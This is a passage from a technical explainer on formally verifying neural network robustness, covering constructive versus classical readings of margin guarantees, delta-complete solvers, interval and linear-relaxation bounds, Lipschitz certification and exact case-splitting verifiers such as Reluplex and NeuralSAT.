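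3. Some program on the list generates each infinite path, since a program computes every function. So every infinite path eventually runs into a block.
4. Block number n removes at most a fraction 2^−n of the longer paths. The first n blocks together remove at most 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^−n, which is less than 1. So for every n, some path with n turns survives.

Nobody can tell in general whether program number n will ever produce its turns, so Julian and Richman delay each block until the turns have appeared. They then place one point above the interval from 0 to 1 for each surviving finite path, at height ½·3^−n for a path with n turns. The function f(x) is the distance from x to the nearest of these points. It is positive at every x, because the path for x ends at a block. Its greatest lower bound is 0, because there are surviving paths of every length, so their points come arbitrarily close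 to the interval.

Classically, such a tree does have an infinite path, but no program computes it, and f is 0 at the corresponding input.

L. E. J. Brouwer's fan theorem excludes such trees. It states that if every infinite path through a tree of left and right turns meets a block, then there is a single number N such that every path meets one within N turns. Julian and Richman proved that the fan theorem is equivalent to "every positive, uniformly continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a positive lower bound". Kawai (2026), in *The strength of the minimum principle in constructive reverse mathematics*, proves the equivalence for general compact spaces from much weaker starting assumptions. The fan theorem is true in classical mathematics, and Brouwer accepted it, but it is false if every function is computable.

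This is probably not a direct problem for anyone verifying a network. *Commutative algebra* (2016), a constructive textbook by Henri Lombardi and Claude Quitté, describes the fan theorem as satisfied in practice, in the sense that whenever people know how to prove constructively that such a tree has no infinite path, they also know how to prove that it is finite. In *Brouwer's Fan Theorem and Convexity* (2018), Berger and Svindland obtain the positive lower bound without the fan theorem for functions that meet a weak convexity condition, though there is no reason to expect a trained network's margin to meet that condition.

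The distinction is still useful, because m > 0 alone doesn't show how much error the guarantee can tolerate. A margin that falls to 10^−12 somewhere is positive, but float32 rounding could easily reverse it. Proving m ≥ q for a stated q avoids the logical issue and provides the number needed to account for rounding.

### "The network chooses class A"

A label is a much less stable thing than a margin. Change the example network so that the score of A is 1 instead of 3.5. When x2 = 0, the margin is

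m = 1 − 2·ReLU(x1)

and there is a tie at x1 = 0.5. Now set x1 to 0.5 + x, where x is the number built from the program P. The margin is −2x. If ties go to A, the network chooses A when P runs forever and B when P halts. A program that named the right class for every real input would decide whether P halts.

No program can compute a classifier's output for every real input in a connected region unless the class is the same throughout. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) prove this in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*. Every computable function on the real numbers is continuous, and a continuous classifier gives the same class throughout a small neighborhood of each input. The inputs of each class therefore form an open set. A connected region, such as a square, cannot be the union of two or more disjoint, nonempty open sets, so only one class can occur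 in it.

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik et al., 2024) shows that a classifier is computable exactly when all its classes are semi-decidable. A class is semi-decidable if a program can confirm membership for every input in it, though the program may run forever on other inputs. A classifier is never computable if two of its classes are at distance zero from each other. If one class is the interval from 0 to 1, the other is the interval from 2 to 3, and no other inputs occur, the classifier is computable because a program can compare the input with 1.5.

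People who need a computable output have several options:

A classifier can return its margin, which lets the user see how close it is to 0. The margin of any ordinary network is a continuous, computable function.

A classifier can return a set of classes instead of a single class. Zhou and colleagues use the example of a classifier that returns c1 for inputs up to 0 and c2 above 0. Its best robust version returns {c1} below 0, {c2} above 0 and {c1, c2} at 0. They prove that every robust version of a non-constant classifier returns more than one class somewhere. In typical applications, the best version does so only on the boundaries between classes, which have zero area. Whether a program can compute this best version is an open problem in general, so in practice the region with two answers is somewhat larger.

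The decision procedure can abstain when the margin m is close to zero. For a chosen tolerance t, it computes m to within t/4 and returns A if the result is above t/2, B if it is below −t/2, and "too close" otherwise. If it returns A, the true margin is positive, and if it returns "too close", the true margin is less than t in size. Near the thresholds, the same input can get A on one run and "too close" on another, but it can never get both A and B.

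Abstaining is compatible with another result of Boche and colleagues, who show that in general no program can act as an "exit flag" that marks exactly the inputs on which an approximate classifier is wrong. Nor can a classifier have an extra class for unfamiliar inputs with an exact border around it. Boche and colleagues conclude that in certain scenarios the answer to "Do they know when they don't know?" is negative for programs on digital hardware. The rule above is still possible because it doesn't mark errors exactly, and also rejects some inputs that it could have classified correctly. The same approach works for one of their examples. For any ε < 1, no computable function stays within ε of the sign function on the whole line, because of the jump at 0, but (2/π)·arctan(x) does so outside an interval around 0 that a program can compute.

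Boche and colleagues also prove that no training algorithm can recover every network exactly from samples of its behavior, although an algorithm can match the samples to any chosen accuracy. A verifier starts from finished weights, so this limit does not affect it.

### "This is the worst input"

A program can compute the lowest value of a continuous margin on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy by evaluating the margin on a fine enough grid and taking the smallest result. *Some Essential Constructive Foundations for Systems and Control* (Osinenko, 2026) uses the same method to compute the distance from a point to a set. The method does not generally find an input that attains the lowest value.

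For the example network, h1 + h2 equals the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None of these exceeds 2 on the square, so m ≥ 1.5, and the margin is exactly 1.5 all along the edge x1 = 1. Now add a small term y·x2 to the score of A, where y is the number whose sign depends on whether P halts at an even or an odd step. The new margin is m + y·x2, and its lowest value is 1.5 − |y|, which is easy to compute. Its location depends on y:

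- If y > 0, the only worst input is (1, −1).
- If y < 0, the only worst input is (1, 1).
- If y = 0, every point on the edge x1 = 1 is a worst input.

Suppose a program returned a worst input for every y. By the substitute for comparison, we can always establish that the second coordinate of that input is greater than −1 or that it is less than 1. In the first case y ≤ 0, and in the second y ≥ 0. We could then use the program to establish y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 0 for every y, which no program can do.

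In this example, a worst input with simple coordinates exists for every y, but no method finds it in all cases. For Julian and Richman's function, no computable input attains the minimum. Kawai proves that "every uniformly continuous function on a compact space attains its minimum" is equivalent to weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. For functions with at most one minimum point, the same claim is equivalent to the weaker fan theorem. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from ties between distant inputs, which optimizers struggle with anyway.

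A fine enough grid always contains an input whose margin is within 0.001 of the minimum, and in practice that input is as useful as an exact worst-case input.

### "It isn't robust, so there is a counterexample"

Suppose someone has shown that "m ≥ 1 everywhere" leads to a contradiction, without finding an input where it fails. A classical mathematician concludes that some input has m < 1, but a constructive mathematician doesn't accept that conclusion without a way to find such an input.

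A search for an input where the margin m is below 1 can go through all pairs of a rational input and an accuracy, compute the margin to that accuracy, and check whether the result proves that m is below 1. If the search never succeeded, m would be at least 1 at every rational input and, by continuity, at every input, which is contradictory. So the search cannot run forever. Concluding that it stops requires Markov's principle, which states that if it is contradictory for all terms of a sequence of 0s and 1s to be 0, then some term is 1.

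The Russian school of constructive mathematics accepts Markov's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most other practitioners view it with suspicion or disbelief, because it puts no limit on how long the search may take. The annual competition avoids the question by requiring a valid counterexample.

Whether a violation can be confirmed depends on how it is defined. If a violation means m < 0, anyone can confirm one with a rational input and a finite computation. If ties also count, so that a violation means m ≤ 0, the only violating input may have a margin of exactly 0, which no finite approximation in real arithmetic can confirm. For Julian and Richman's function, a violating input exists classically, but no program can compute it.

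| Claim | Classical reading | Constructive reading | Wording that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m ≥ q everywhere | No input has m < q | The same | m ≥ q, with q a stated fraction |
| m > 0 everywhere | Some q > 0 is a lower bound | Each input has its own gap; a common q may require the fan theorem | m ≥ q, with q > 0 stated |
| The network chooses a class | Every input has exactly one class | No program names the class for every real input, unless it is constant | A margin, a set of classes, or a class with the option to abstain |
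| There is a worst input | Some input attains the minimum | The minimum is computable; an input attaining it may not be | The minimum to within ε, with an input that comes within ε of it |
| Not robust, so a counterexample exists | Some input has m < q | True with Markov's principle | A specific input with m < q |

### When the choice makes no difference

Every difficulty so far came from an input or a weight that is available only through approximations. Trained weights are floating-point numbers, so they are rational. If the activation is ReLU and the corners of the input region are also rational, most of these difficulties disappear.

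In such a network the region splits into finitely many pieces, on each of which the margin is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The margin on each piece is lowest at a corner, and the corners are rational because they solve linear equations with rational coefficients. A program can therefore find a rational worst input and compare its margin with q as two fractions. This makes "the guarantee holds or there is a counterexample" a constructive theorem, and its proof needs neither the fan theorem nor Markov's principle. A program can also name the class for every rational input, but it still cannot do so for an arbitrary real input.

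Floating-point semantics is simpler still. There are finitely many inputs, and comparing two floating-point numbers always finishes, so in principle a program could check any guarantee one input at a time. The three-way comparison fails for NaN ("not a number"), the value used for results such as 0/0, because NaN is neither less than, equal to, nor greater than anything. A program can detect this immediately.

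Boche and colleagues similarly conclude that the failures of computability don't arise in quantized problems, where inputs come from a discrete set. But they add that the quantization function is not computable, because rounding a real number to the nearest level jumps at the midpoint between two levels. A camera's sensor avoids this by returning a nearby level that is not always the nearest. A guarantee about what the camera sees should therefore cover the neighboring levels too.

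Other ingredients bring the gap back:

- **Smooth activations.** Sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped functions built from exponentials, usually give irrational outputs even for rational inputs, so a program works with approximations and may never settle a tie. Exact decisions about exponentials are a separate and harder question.
- **Square roots.** They appear as soon as a specification measures ordinary straight-line distance. They also produce irrational numbers, but exact comparison survives, because Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide every statement built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. The cost is very high.
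- **Limits.** If someone defines a weight as the value that training would reach after infinitely many steps, it is known only through approximations, like the number built from P.

### Proved, or violated once the limits loosen

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, turned the substitute for comparison into a standard for solvers. A solver receives a formula that describes a violation and a positive fraction δ. The δ-weakening of the formula loosens each constraint by δ, so that x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ. A procedure is delta-complete if it always returns one of two answers:

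- **unsat:** no input satisfies the original formula, so the guarantee is proved.
- **δ-sat:** some input satisfies the loosened formula.

A formula can be unsatisfiable while its δ-weakening is satisfiable, and then a δ-complete solver may return either "unsat" or "δ-sat". An "unsat" answer is as strong as an exact solver's, but "δ-sat" shows only that the guarantee fails or comes within δ of failing.

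Gao and colleagues prove that such a procedure exists whenever the variables have bounded ranges and the functions are computable, which includes exponentials and sines. Their proof uses a grid, which the example network can illustrate. For the guarantee m ≥ 1 and δ = 0.1, the violation is m < 1 and the loosened violation is m < 1.1.

1. Find out how fast the margin can change. If each input moves by at most d, then m changes by at most 2d.
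2. Choose a grid with spacing 1/64. That gives 129 values per input and 16,641 pairs. Every point of the square is within 1/128 of a grid point in each coordinate, so its margin differs from the margin there by at most 1/64, or about 0.016.
3. Compute m at each grid point to within δ/8 = 0.0125.
4. If some result is 1.05 or less, the true margin there is at most 1.0625, which is below 1.1. Return "δ-sat".
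5. If all results are above 1.05, the true margin is above 1.0375 at every grid point and above 1.02 everywhere else. Return "unsat".

The lowest margin on the grid is 1.5, so the answer is "unsat", which proves m ≥ 1. In effect, the procedure applied the usable comparison to the minimum, establishing that it is greater than 1 or less than 1.1, without having to decide whether a real number equals 1.

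With δ = 0.6, the loosened violation is m < 1.6. The guarantee m ≥ 1 is still true, but some inputs have a margin below 1.6, so a delta-complete solver may return either answer. The same is true of the strongest guarantee, m ≥ 1.5, for any positive δ. An exact solver for ReLU networks can still prove it.

The grid is used for the proof and would be impractical as an algorithm, since 129 values per pixel would give more than 10^1650 grid points for an image with 784 pixels. Working solvers narrow down ranges of inputs instead. Exact satisfiability is undecidable once formulas contain the sine function, but the relaxed problem with exponentials and trigonometric functions is NP-complete, as is exact verification of ReLU networks. The companion paper, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012), extends the result to formulas that mix "for every" with "there exists", and shows that the problem becomes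 undecidable again if either the bounds on the variables or the tolerance is dropped.

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to network robustness in a verifier named Charon. Charon searches for an input with the lowest margin, tries to prove the property if that margin is positive, and splits the region if it finds neither a counterexample nor a proof. When Charon reports "verified", the property holds. When it reports a counterexample, the input is within δ of being a true one, so a user who needs a real violation should evaluate the network at that input. Charon solved 2.6 times as many benchmark problems as the earlier verifier ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, another earlier verifier.

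### The case for each side

Bishop argued that a claim of existence should give people something they can use. Osinenko applies this argument to engineering. Control theorists often prove that an optimal control policy exists and then run an approximation of it, but the theorem may not show how to find one. If there are several optimal policies, it may be impossible to compute one stably, as in the example with the term y·x2. Osinenko asks that a claimed object come with finite data and a method for approximating it to any accuracy, but does not reject classical analysis. Most of the definitions and proofs stay close to the classical ones.

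The classical reply is that an algorithm and its correctness proof are separate things. Konečný and colleagues grant that a constructive proof of existence yields an algorithm, but they point out that such proofs are harder to find and may not be worth the extra effort when the goal is only to verify an existing algorithm. In their Rocq library, the algorithms work only on data that a program can handle, while the proofs about them use classical real numbers. Rocq then converts the algorithms into Haskell programs, which run about as fast as unverified packages for the same job.

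For a bound on a network's margin, the classical reply seems largely right. The useful content of "m ≥ 1 on the square" is the number 1 and the region, and both are already in the statement, so a constructive proof would add little. The case for a constructive proof is stronger when the guarantee is that some object exists, such as a counterexample, a worst input or a steering command that keeps a car on the road, because a classical proof can be correct without giving the engineer a way to compute the object.

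## Compute a bound by passing sets of inputs through the network

Verifiers usually prove a bound m ≥ q by starting from a set of inputs instead of a single input and computing, layer by layer, a set that contains every possible result. The set must be simple enough to compute with, such as a range for each neuron, so it usually also contains values that no input produces. These extra values can make the bound lower than the true minimum, but the bound still holds.

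The main methods are interval bound propagation, linear relaxation and Lipschitz certification. All three analyze the network as if it were computed in real arithmetic. A program that runs these methods in floating-point arithmetic also introduces its own rounding errors, which need separate treatment.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If an input x lies between l and u, then w·x lies between w·l and w·u when the weight w is positive, and between w·u and w·l when w is negative. So the lower limit of a weighted sum uses l for inputs with positive weights and u for inputs with negative weights, and the upper limit swaps them. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so for an input between l and u its limits are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

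On the example network, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1:

1. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 1 = 2.
2. The difference x1 − x2 has a negative weight on x2, so its lower limit is −1 − 1 = −2 and its upper limit is 1 − (−1) = 2.
3. ReLU(−2) = 0 and ReLU(2) = 2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2.
4. The score B = h1 + h2 lies between 0 and 4.
5. The margin m = 3.5 − B lies between −0.5 and 3.5.

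The result m ≥ −0.5 is true, but it doesn't even show that class A wins.

To prove that such limits are always correct, it is enough to look at one operation at a time. George and colleagues state the soundness condition in a general form, which for intervals becomes:

if every input of the operation lies in its interval, then the result lies in the output interval

The rules for weighted sums and ReLU satisfy this condition, by the arguments above. A network is a finite list of operations, each of which uses only the network's inputs and earlier results. Induction along the list does the rest:

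- **Start.** Every input in the region lies in the intervals that define the region.
- **Step.** Take any input in the region and suppose that the first k results lie in their intervals. The next operation uses only the inputs and these results, so by the soundness condition its result lies in its interval too.

Every result, including m, therefore lies in its interval for every input in the region. The induction doesn't depend on which operations the network contains, so someone who adds a new kind of layer only has to prove the condition for that layer.

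The bound on the example is poor because h1 + h2 can reach 4 only if both neurons reach 2 at the same input, but h1 = 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 = 2 only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x1 and x2. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates the problem with the same two sums. Adding x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 gives 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2, whereas adding their intervals gives −4 to 4.

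The loss compounds with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the hidden neurons in their version of a tighter method. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.64 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons and by up to 792 on one with six layers, though the bounds were still sound.

Computing interval bounds is fast because it takes only two forward passes through the network, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019). Training can make the bounds much tighter. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks to keep their own interval bounds tight and achieved better verified accuracy than more sophisticated methods did at the time. This training is delicate, so it begins with the ordinary loss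 and a tiny input region, then slowly increases the weight of the interval loss and the size of the region. Interval bounds usually prove nothing about a network trained without verification in mind.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions of its input, so the bound can still be a function of x1 and x2. CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known methods of this kind, and the competition winner α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN.

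Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z, and if u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0, so no approximation is necessary. The remaining case is l < 0 < u. The upper line goes through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its equation is

upper(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l)

For z ≤ 0, ReLU(z) is 0 and the line is at least 0, because z ≥ l. For z ≥ 0, ReLU(z) is z, and the line exceeds it by

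u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l)

which is at least 0 because l is negative and z ≤ u. No valid upper line can be lower, since it would have to pass below one of the two ends.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works as the lower line, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

The method then starts from m and works backwards. To get a lower bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its lower line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its upper line, so every replacement can only lower the result. In the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, and the upper line is z/2 + 1:

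1. In m = 3.5 − h1 − h2, both neurons have negative coefficients, so both need upper lines.
2. These are h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1.
3. Substituting them gives m ≥ 1.5 − x1, because the x2 terms cancel.
4. Since x1 ≤ 1, m ≥ 0.5.

This proves that class A wins everywhere on the square, but it doesn't show whether m ≥ 1. The improvement comes entirely from the substitution. If x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 could vary independently between −2 and 2, the same two lines would give m ≥ −0.5, as intervals did.

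In a deeper network, the method repeats the replacement for each layer until only the inputs remain. The resulting linear function takes its lowest value on a box when every input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and every input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves soundness by induction over layers. If the method gives valid lower bounds for all weighted sums of one layer's outputs, it also gives valid lower bounds for those of the next layer.

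The lines depend on the limits l and u, so the method first computes these by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output. One backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). But a full analysis can need two passes per hidden neuron, one for each limit. A graphics processor (GPU) runs these passes in large batches.

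### Tuning the lower slope

The slope α played no part in the bound m ≥ 0.5, because both neurons needed upper lines. It does affect the upper bound on m, which uses the lower lines:

m ≤ 3.5 − α1(x1 + x2) − α2(x1 − x2)

Setting both slopes to 0 gives m ≤ 3.5, which is the exact maximum. Setting both to 1 gives m ≤ 3.5 − 2·x1, so m ≤ 5.5. Both bounds are true, but the second is much weaker.

DeepPoly sets α to 0 if −l ≥ u and to 1 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the two lines for that neuron, which is a reasonable guess but ignores the rest of the network. α-CROWN instead adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a true bound, so the result holds even if the optimizer stops early or has bugs, as long as it keeps the slopes in that range.

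George and colleagues compared the methods on 30 robustness problems for handwritten-digit classifiers. Their Lean implementation proved none with intervals and 6 with linear relaxation, and tuning the slopes didn't increase that number. An external α-CROWN program proved 13 in about 8 seconds.

### Lipschitz certification

A Lipschitz constant L for the margin limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the margin at x is m(x), it is at least m(x) − L·ε at every input within distance ε of x. The intended class therefore wins throughout that region if

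m(x) > L·ε

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Toby Murray, 2026) gives this test with a separate constant for each rival class. Distance here means straight-line distance, so the region is a ball rather than a box.

The simplest way to get L is to multiply limits for the individual layers. A weighted-sum layer increases distances by at most its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases distances, so its constant is 1. For the example network:

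1. The hidden layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). The squared length of the result is 2(x1² + x2²), so the layer stretches every vector by exactly √2.
2. ReLU contributes a factor of 1.
3. If (h1, h2) moves by a distance d, then h1 + h2 changes by at most √2·d.
4. The product is √2 × 1 × √2 = 2.

At the origin m = 3.5, so m ≥ 1.5 within distance 1. This bound is exact, because m = 1.5 at (1, 0). A disc of radius 1 does not reach the corners of the square, which are √2 from the origin. Using ε = √2 covers the whole square and gives m ≥ 3.5 − 2√2, or about 0.67, which is better than the 0.5 from linear relaxation.

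The example is unusually favorable because its hidden layer stretches all directions equally. In most networks, the direction that one layer stretches most isn't the direction that the next layer stretches most, so the product of the norms is far too large. Chiu and colleagues computed products between 325 and 1,132 for five image classifiers trained without any limit on the constant. They tested the classifier with the largest product at a distance of 0.15, where a constant of 1,132 would let a score move by 170. Zhou and colleagues point out that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for ReLU networks and that even good approximations are hard to compute.

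#### Why the norm needs an upper bound

Overestimating L makes the test reject some safe inputs, while underestimating it can make the test accept unsafe ones. In the example, using 1.4 for √2 gives a product of 1.96 and a bound of 1.54 within distance 1 of the origin, which is false at (1, 0).

Power iteration, the standard algorithm for spectral norms, makes this kind of error. It measures how much the weights stretch one vector and repeatedly improves the vector, but the weights stretch no vector by more than the norm, so the answer approaches the norm from below. Toby Murray instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. The square root of the sum of the squared weights is never less than the spectral norm. For the hidden layer of the example, whose weight matrix W has the entries 1, 1, 1 and −1, it is 2. The spectral norm of WᵀW, the transpose of W times W, is the square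 of the norm of W, so applying the same formula to WᵀW and taking a square root gives another upper bound, 1.68. Repeating the step gives 1.54, then 1.48, and so on down towards the spectral norm of W, √2 ≈ 1.414. Every step gives a sound upper bound, apart from rounding.

The same concern applies to estimates for the whole network. Zhou and colleagues describe CLEVER, a method that estimates the constant statistically. It works on large networks but can significantly underestimate the constant.

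### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

All three methods extend beyond ReLU, but each new function needs its own proof.

Intervals are easy to pass through a function that only increases. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the interval from l to u onto the interval from sigmoid(l) to sigmoid(u). Swish, which is z·sigmoid(z), is harder because it decreases and then increases. On the interval from −2 to 0, its values at the ends are −0.238 and 0, but it reaches −0.278 in between, so an interval built from the ends alone would leave out some of the outputs.

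For linear relaxation, *Certified but Private* (2026) defines what a valid pair of lines is for an activation function σ:

a·z + b ≤ σ(z) ≤ c·z + d for every z between l and u

The line between the two ends of the graph worked as an upper line for ReLU but may fail for the sigmoid. Between −2 and 2, its height at z = 1 is 0.690, whereas sigmoid(1) is 0.731. The tangent to the sigmoid at z = 1 is a valid upper line, and the proof has two parts:

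- For z ≥ 0 the curve bends downwards, so it stays below its tangent.
- For z ≤ 0 the curve bends upwards, so it stays below any line that is above it at both ends of that stretch. At z = −2 the tangent's height is 0.141 and the curve's is 0.119. At z = 0 they are 0.534 and 0.5.

Even rounding the coefficients can make linear bounds invalid. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) gives two lines that an existing tool computed to bound the sigmoid between −1.5 and 5.5. The lower line is 0.11x + 0.35 and the upper line is 0.22x + 0.51. At x = −1.5, the sigmoid is 0.1824, but the lower line is at 0.185 and the upper line is at 0.180. Both bounds are therefore invalid when rounded to two decimals, presumably because the original lines touch the curve there.

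LinSyn automates the search for lines. It samples the function, fits candidate lines to the samples, shifts them by an estimated error, and then uses dReal, a delta-complete solver, to prove that they bound the function on the whole interval. This usually takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines. LinSyn also gives tighter bounds for functions like Swish because it treats the function as a whole. The earlier tool bounds the sigmoid first and then multiplies the result by x, which loses some of the information that both factors come from the same x. LinSyn's final bounds were often 2 to 5 times tighter.

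Softmax computes e^s for each score s and divides each result by their sum. A verifier can ignore softmax at the end of a classifier but must bound it inside a network. Each output grows with its own score and shrinks as any other score grows, so the verifier computes the output's lower limit from the lower limit of its own score and the upper limits of all the others. For linear relaxation, a tool can split softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, and bound each step linearly.

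Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies numbers that both depend on the input: an entry q of a "query" and an entry k of a "key". Suppose q lies between a and b, and k lies between c and d. Then (q − a)(k − c) ≥ 0, because neither factor is negative, and so

q·k ≥ c·q + a·k − a·c

The right side is linear in q and k, which makes it a plane that a verifier can substitute backwards. Starting from (b − q)(d − k) ≥ 0 gives a second plane:

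q·k ≥ d·q + b·k − b·d

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two planes with an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, which plays the same role as the slope α. The second plane is valid only while q and k stay within their ranges. Their lemma mistakenly allows any real q and k, so a machine-checked proof would have to include the range condition.

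Lipschitz certification works well for sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 1/4, but badly for attention. Attention uses the product q·k, which changes with q at rate k, so larger inputs allow faster changes and no single constant bounds the rate for all inputs. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) say they left attention out of their networks because this rate is not straightforward to control.

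### Cost, tightness and network size

| Method | Work per input | Bound on the example, whole square | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two forward passes | −0.5 | Any size, but usually useless without special training |
| Linear relaxation | Backward passes, up to two per hidden neuron | 0.5 | Millions of neurons |
| Lipschitz test | One forward pass, once L is known | 0.67 | 1 to 2 billion parameters, if designed for it |

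The shape of the input region matters as much as the method. Linear relaxation works well for boxes, where each pixel varies separately. To handle a ball, α-CROWN encloses the neurons' possible values in a box at each layer, and the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, or 28 times for n = 784. Chiu and colleagues instead keep the tilted shape that a layer's weights turn the ball into, and adjust the relaxation's lines to fit it. They tested several methods on images within a given Euclidean distance of the originals. Each entry below shows the share of images that the network classified correctly and the method proved robust, with the average time per image. The last column shows the share on which an attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit for any sound method.

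| Network | Product of layer norms | Lipschitz test | α-CROWN | Chiu and colleagues | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small constant, three layers | 0.98 | 29% (0.02 s) | 1.5% (1.38 s) | 44% (2.10 s) | 50.5% |
| Digits, small constant, seven layers | 1.21 | 77% (1.00 s) | 0% (8.21 s) | 82.5% (5.05 s) | 84% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 1,132 | 0% (0.40 s) | 3% (2.34 s) | 69% (10.07 s) | 98% |
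| Small photos, trained against attacks | 632 | 0% (0.40 s) | 0.5% (2.51 s) | 39.5% (24.57 s) | 63.5% |

The Lipschitz test beats α-CROWN on the networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant and proves nothing on the other two. These networks are small, and the third has about 166,000 parameters.

LipNeXt is a network designed for the Lipschitz approach. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, which means they preserve the length of every vector, so each layer has a constant of 1 and the product doesn't grow with depth. Instead of attention, it shifts some of the numbers at each image position to a neighboring position, which also preserves length. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a version with 2 billion parameters classified 57.0% of images correctly and certified 41.2% of all images at a distance of 36/255. A version trained for distance 1 classified 41.0% correctly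 and certified 22.4%. Ordinary classifiers, which lack these certificates, are far more accurate on ImageNet.

Memory often limits linear relaxation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 GB on one GPU to bound a batch of 2,048 inputs for a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and half as much per GPU when they split the work between two. The adjustable slopes can take far more memory than the network. For one digit classifier with about 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 GB because the verifier handled 4,096 cases at once and needed separate slopes for each.

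Transformers are even harder to verify. Liu and colleagues verified sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact language model with four. With six layers, they could prove robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large by tuning the planes instead of using the earlier fixed ones, but the average time on one dataset rose from 11 seconds to 974. The guarantee covers changes to the list of numbers that represents one word, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few nearby lists may correspond to real words.

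Since all these lower bounds are valid, a verifier can compute several and keep the highest. For the example network on the square, the best of the three is 0.67, so the verifier still returns "unknown" when asked whether m is at least 1, even though the true minimum is 1.5.

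## Get an exact answer by splitting into cases

The quick bounds left "m ≥ 1" undecided because a straight line cannot match the bend in a ReLU. Fixing the sign of the neuron's sum removes the bend. If the sum is at least 0, the neuron is on and outputs the sum, and if it is at most 0, the neuron is off and outputs 0. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is one linear function, and the conditions that define the case are linear too. Finding the lowest value of a linear function under linear conditions is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

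The example network has two neurons, so it has four cases:

| Case | Conditions | m in this case | Lowest m | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 3.5 − 2·x1 | 1.5 | The whole edge x1 = 1 |
| Only h1 on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 3.5 − x1 − x2 | 1.5 | (1, 1) |
| Only h2 on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 3.5 − x1 + x2 | 1.5 | (1, −1) |
| Both off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Everywhere |

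The four cases cover the square, so the minimum of m is exactly 1.5, which proves m ≥ 1. The exact minimum also decides every other threshold. For example, m ≥ 1.5 is true, and m ≥ 1.6 is false, with (1, 0) as a counterexample. Because m reaches its minimum along a whole edge, two correct solvers can return different worst inputs.

Listing every case works for two neurons but is impractical for many. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons each, which gives 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. But many neurons never change sign within the region, many patterns are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, and a quickly computed bound can often settle a huge group of patterns at once. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they use these facts.

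### Solvers for logic and arithmetic

Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou treat the network as a list of linear equations plus one condition per neuron, h = ReLU(z). The solver first finds values that satisfy the linear equations, even if some ReLU conditions fail. It then repairs the failed conditions one at a time. It splits a neuron into on and off cases only when repairs to its condition keep failing, so many neurons never need a split.

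NeuralSAT adds a technique from logic solvers, conflict-driven clause learning. Whenever a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records the choices responsible and never tries them together again. To look for a violation m < 1 in the example network, it could proceed like this:

1. Suppose h1 is off. Then m = 3.5 − h2, and h2 is at most 2, so m ≥ 1.5. This contradicts m < 1, so the solver records that h1 must be on.
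2. Suppose h2 is also on. Then m = 3.5 − 2·x1 ≥ 1.5, another contradiction.
3. Suppose h2 is off instead. Then m = 3.5 − x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5, and no possibility remains.

The first contradiction ruled out two of the four cases. In a network with 300 neurons, a contradiction that involves only three of them rules out an eighth of all patterns.

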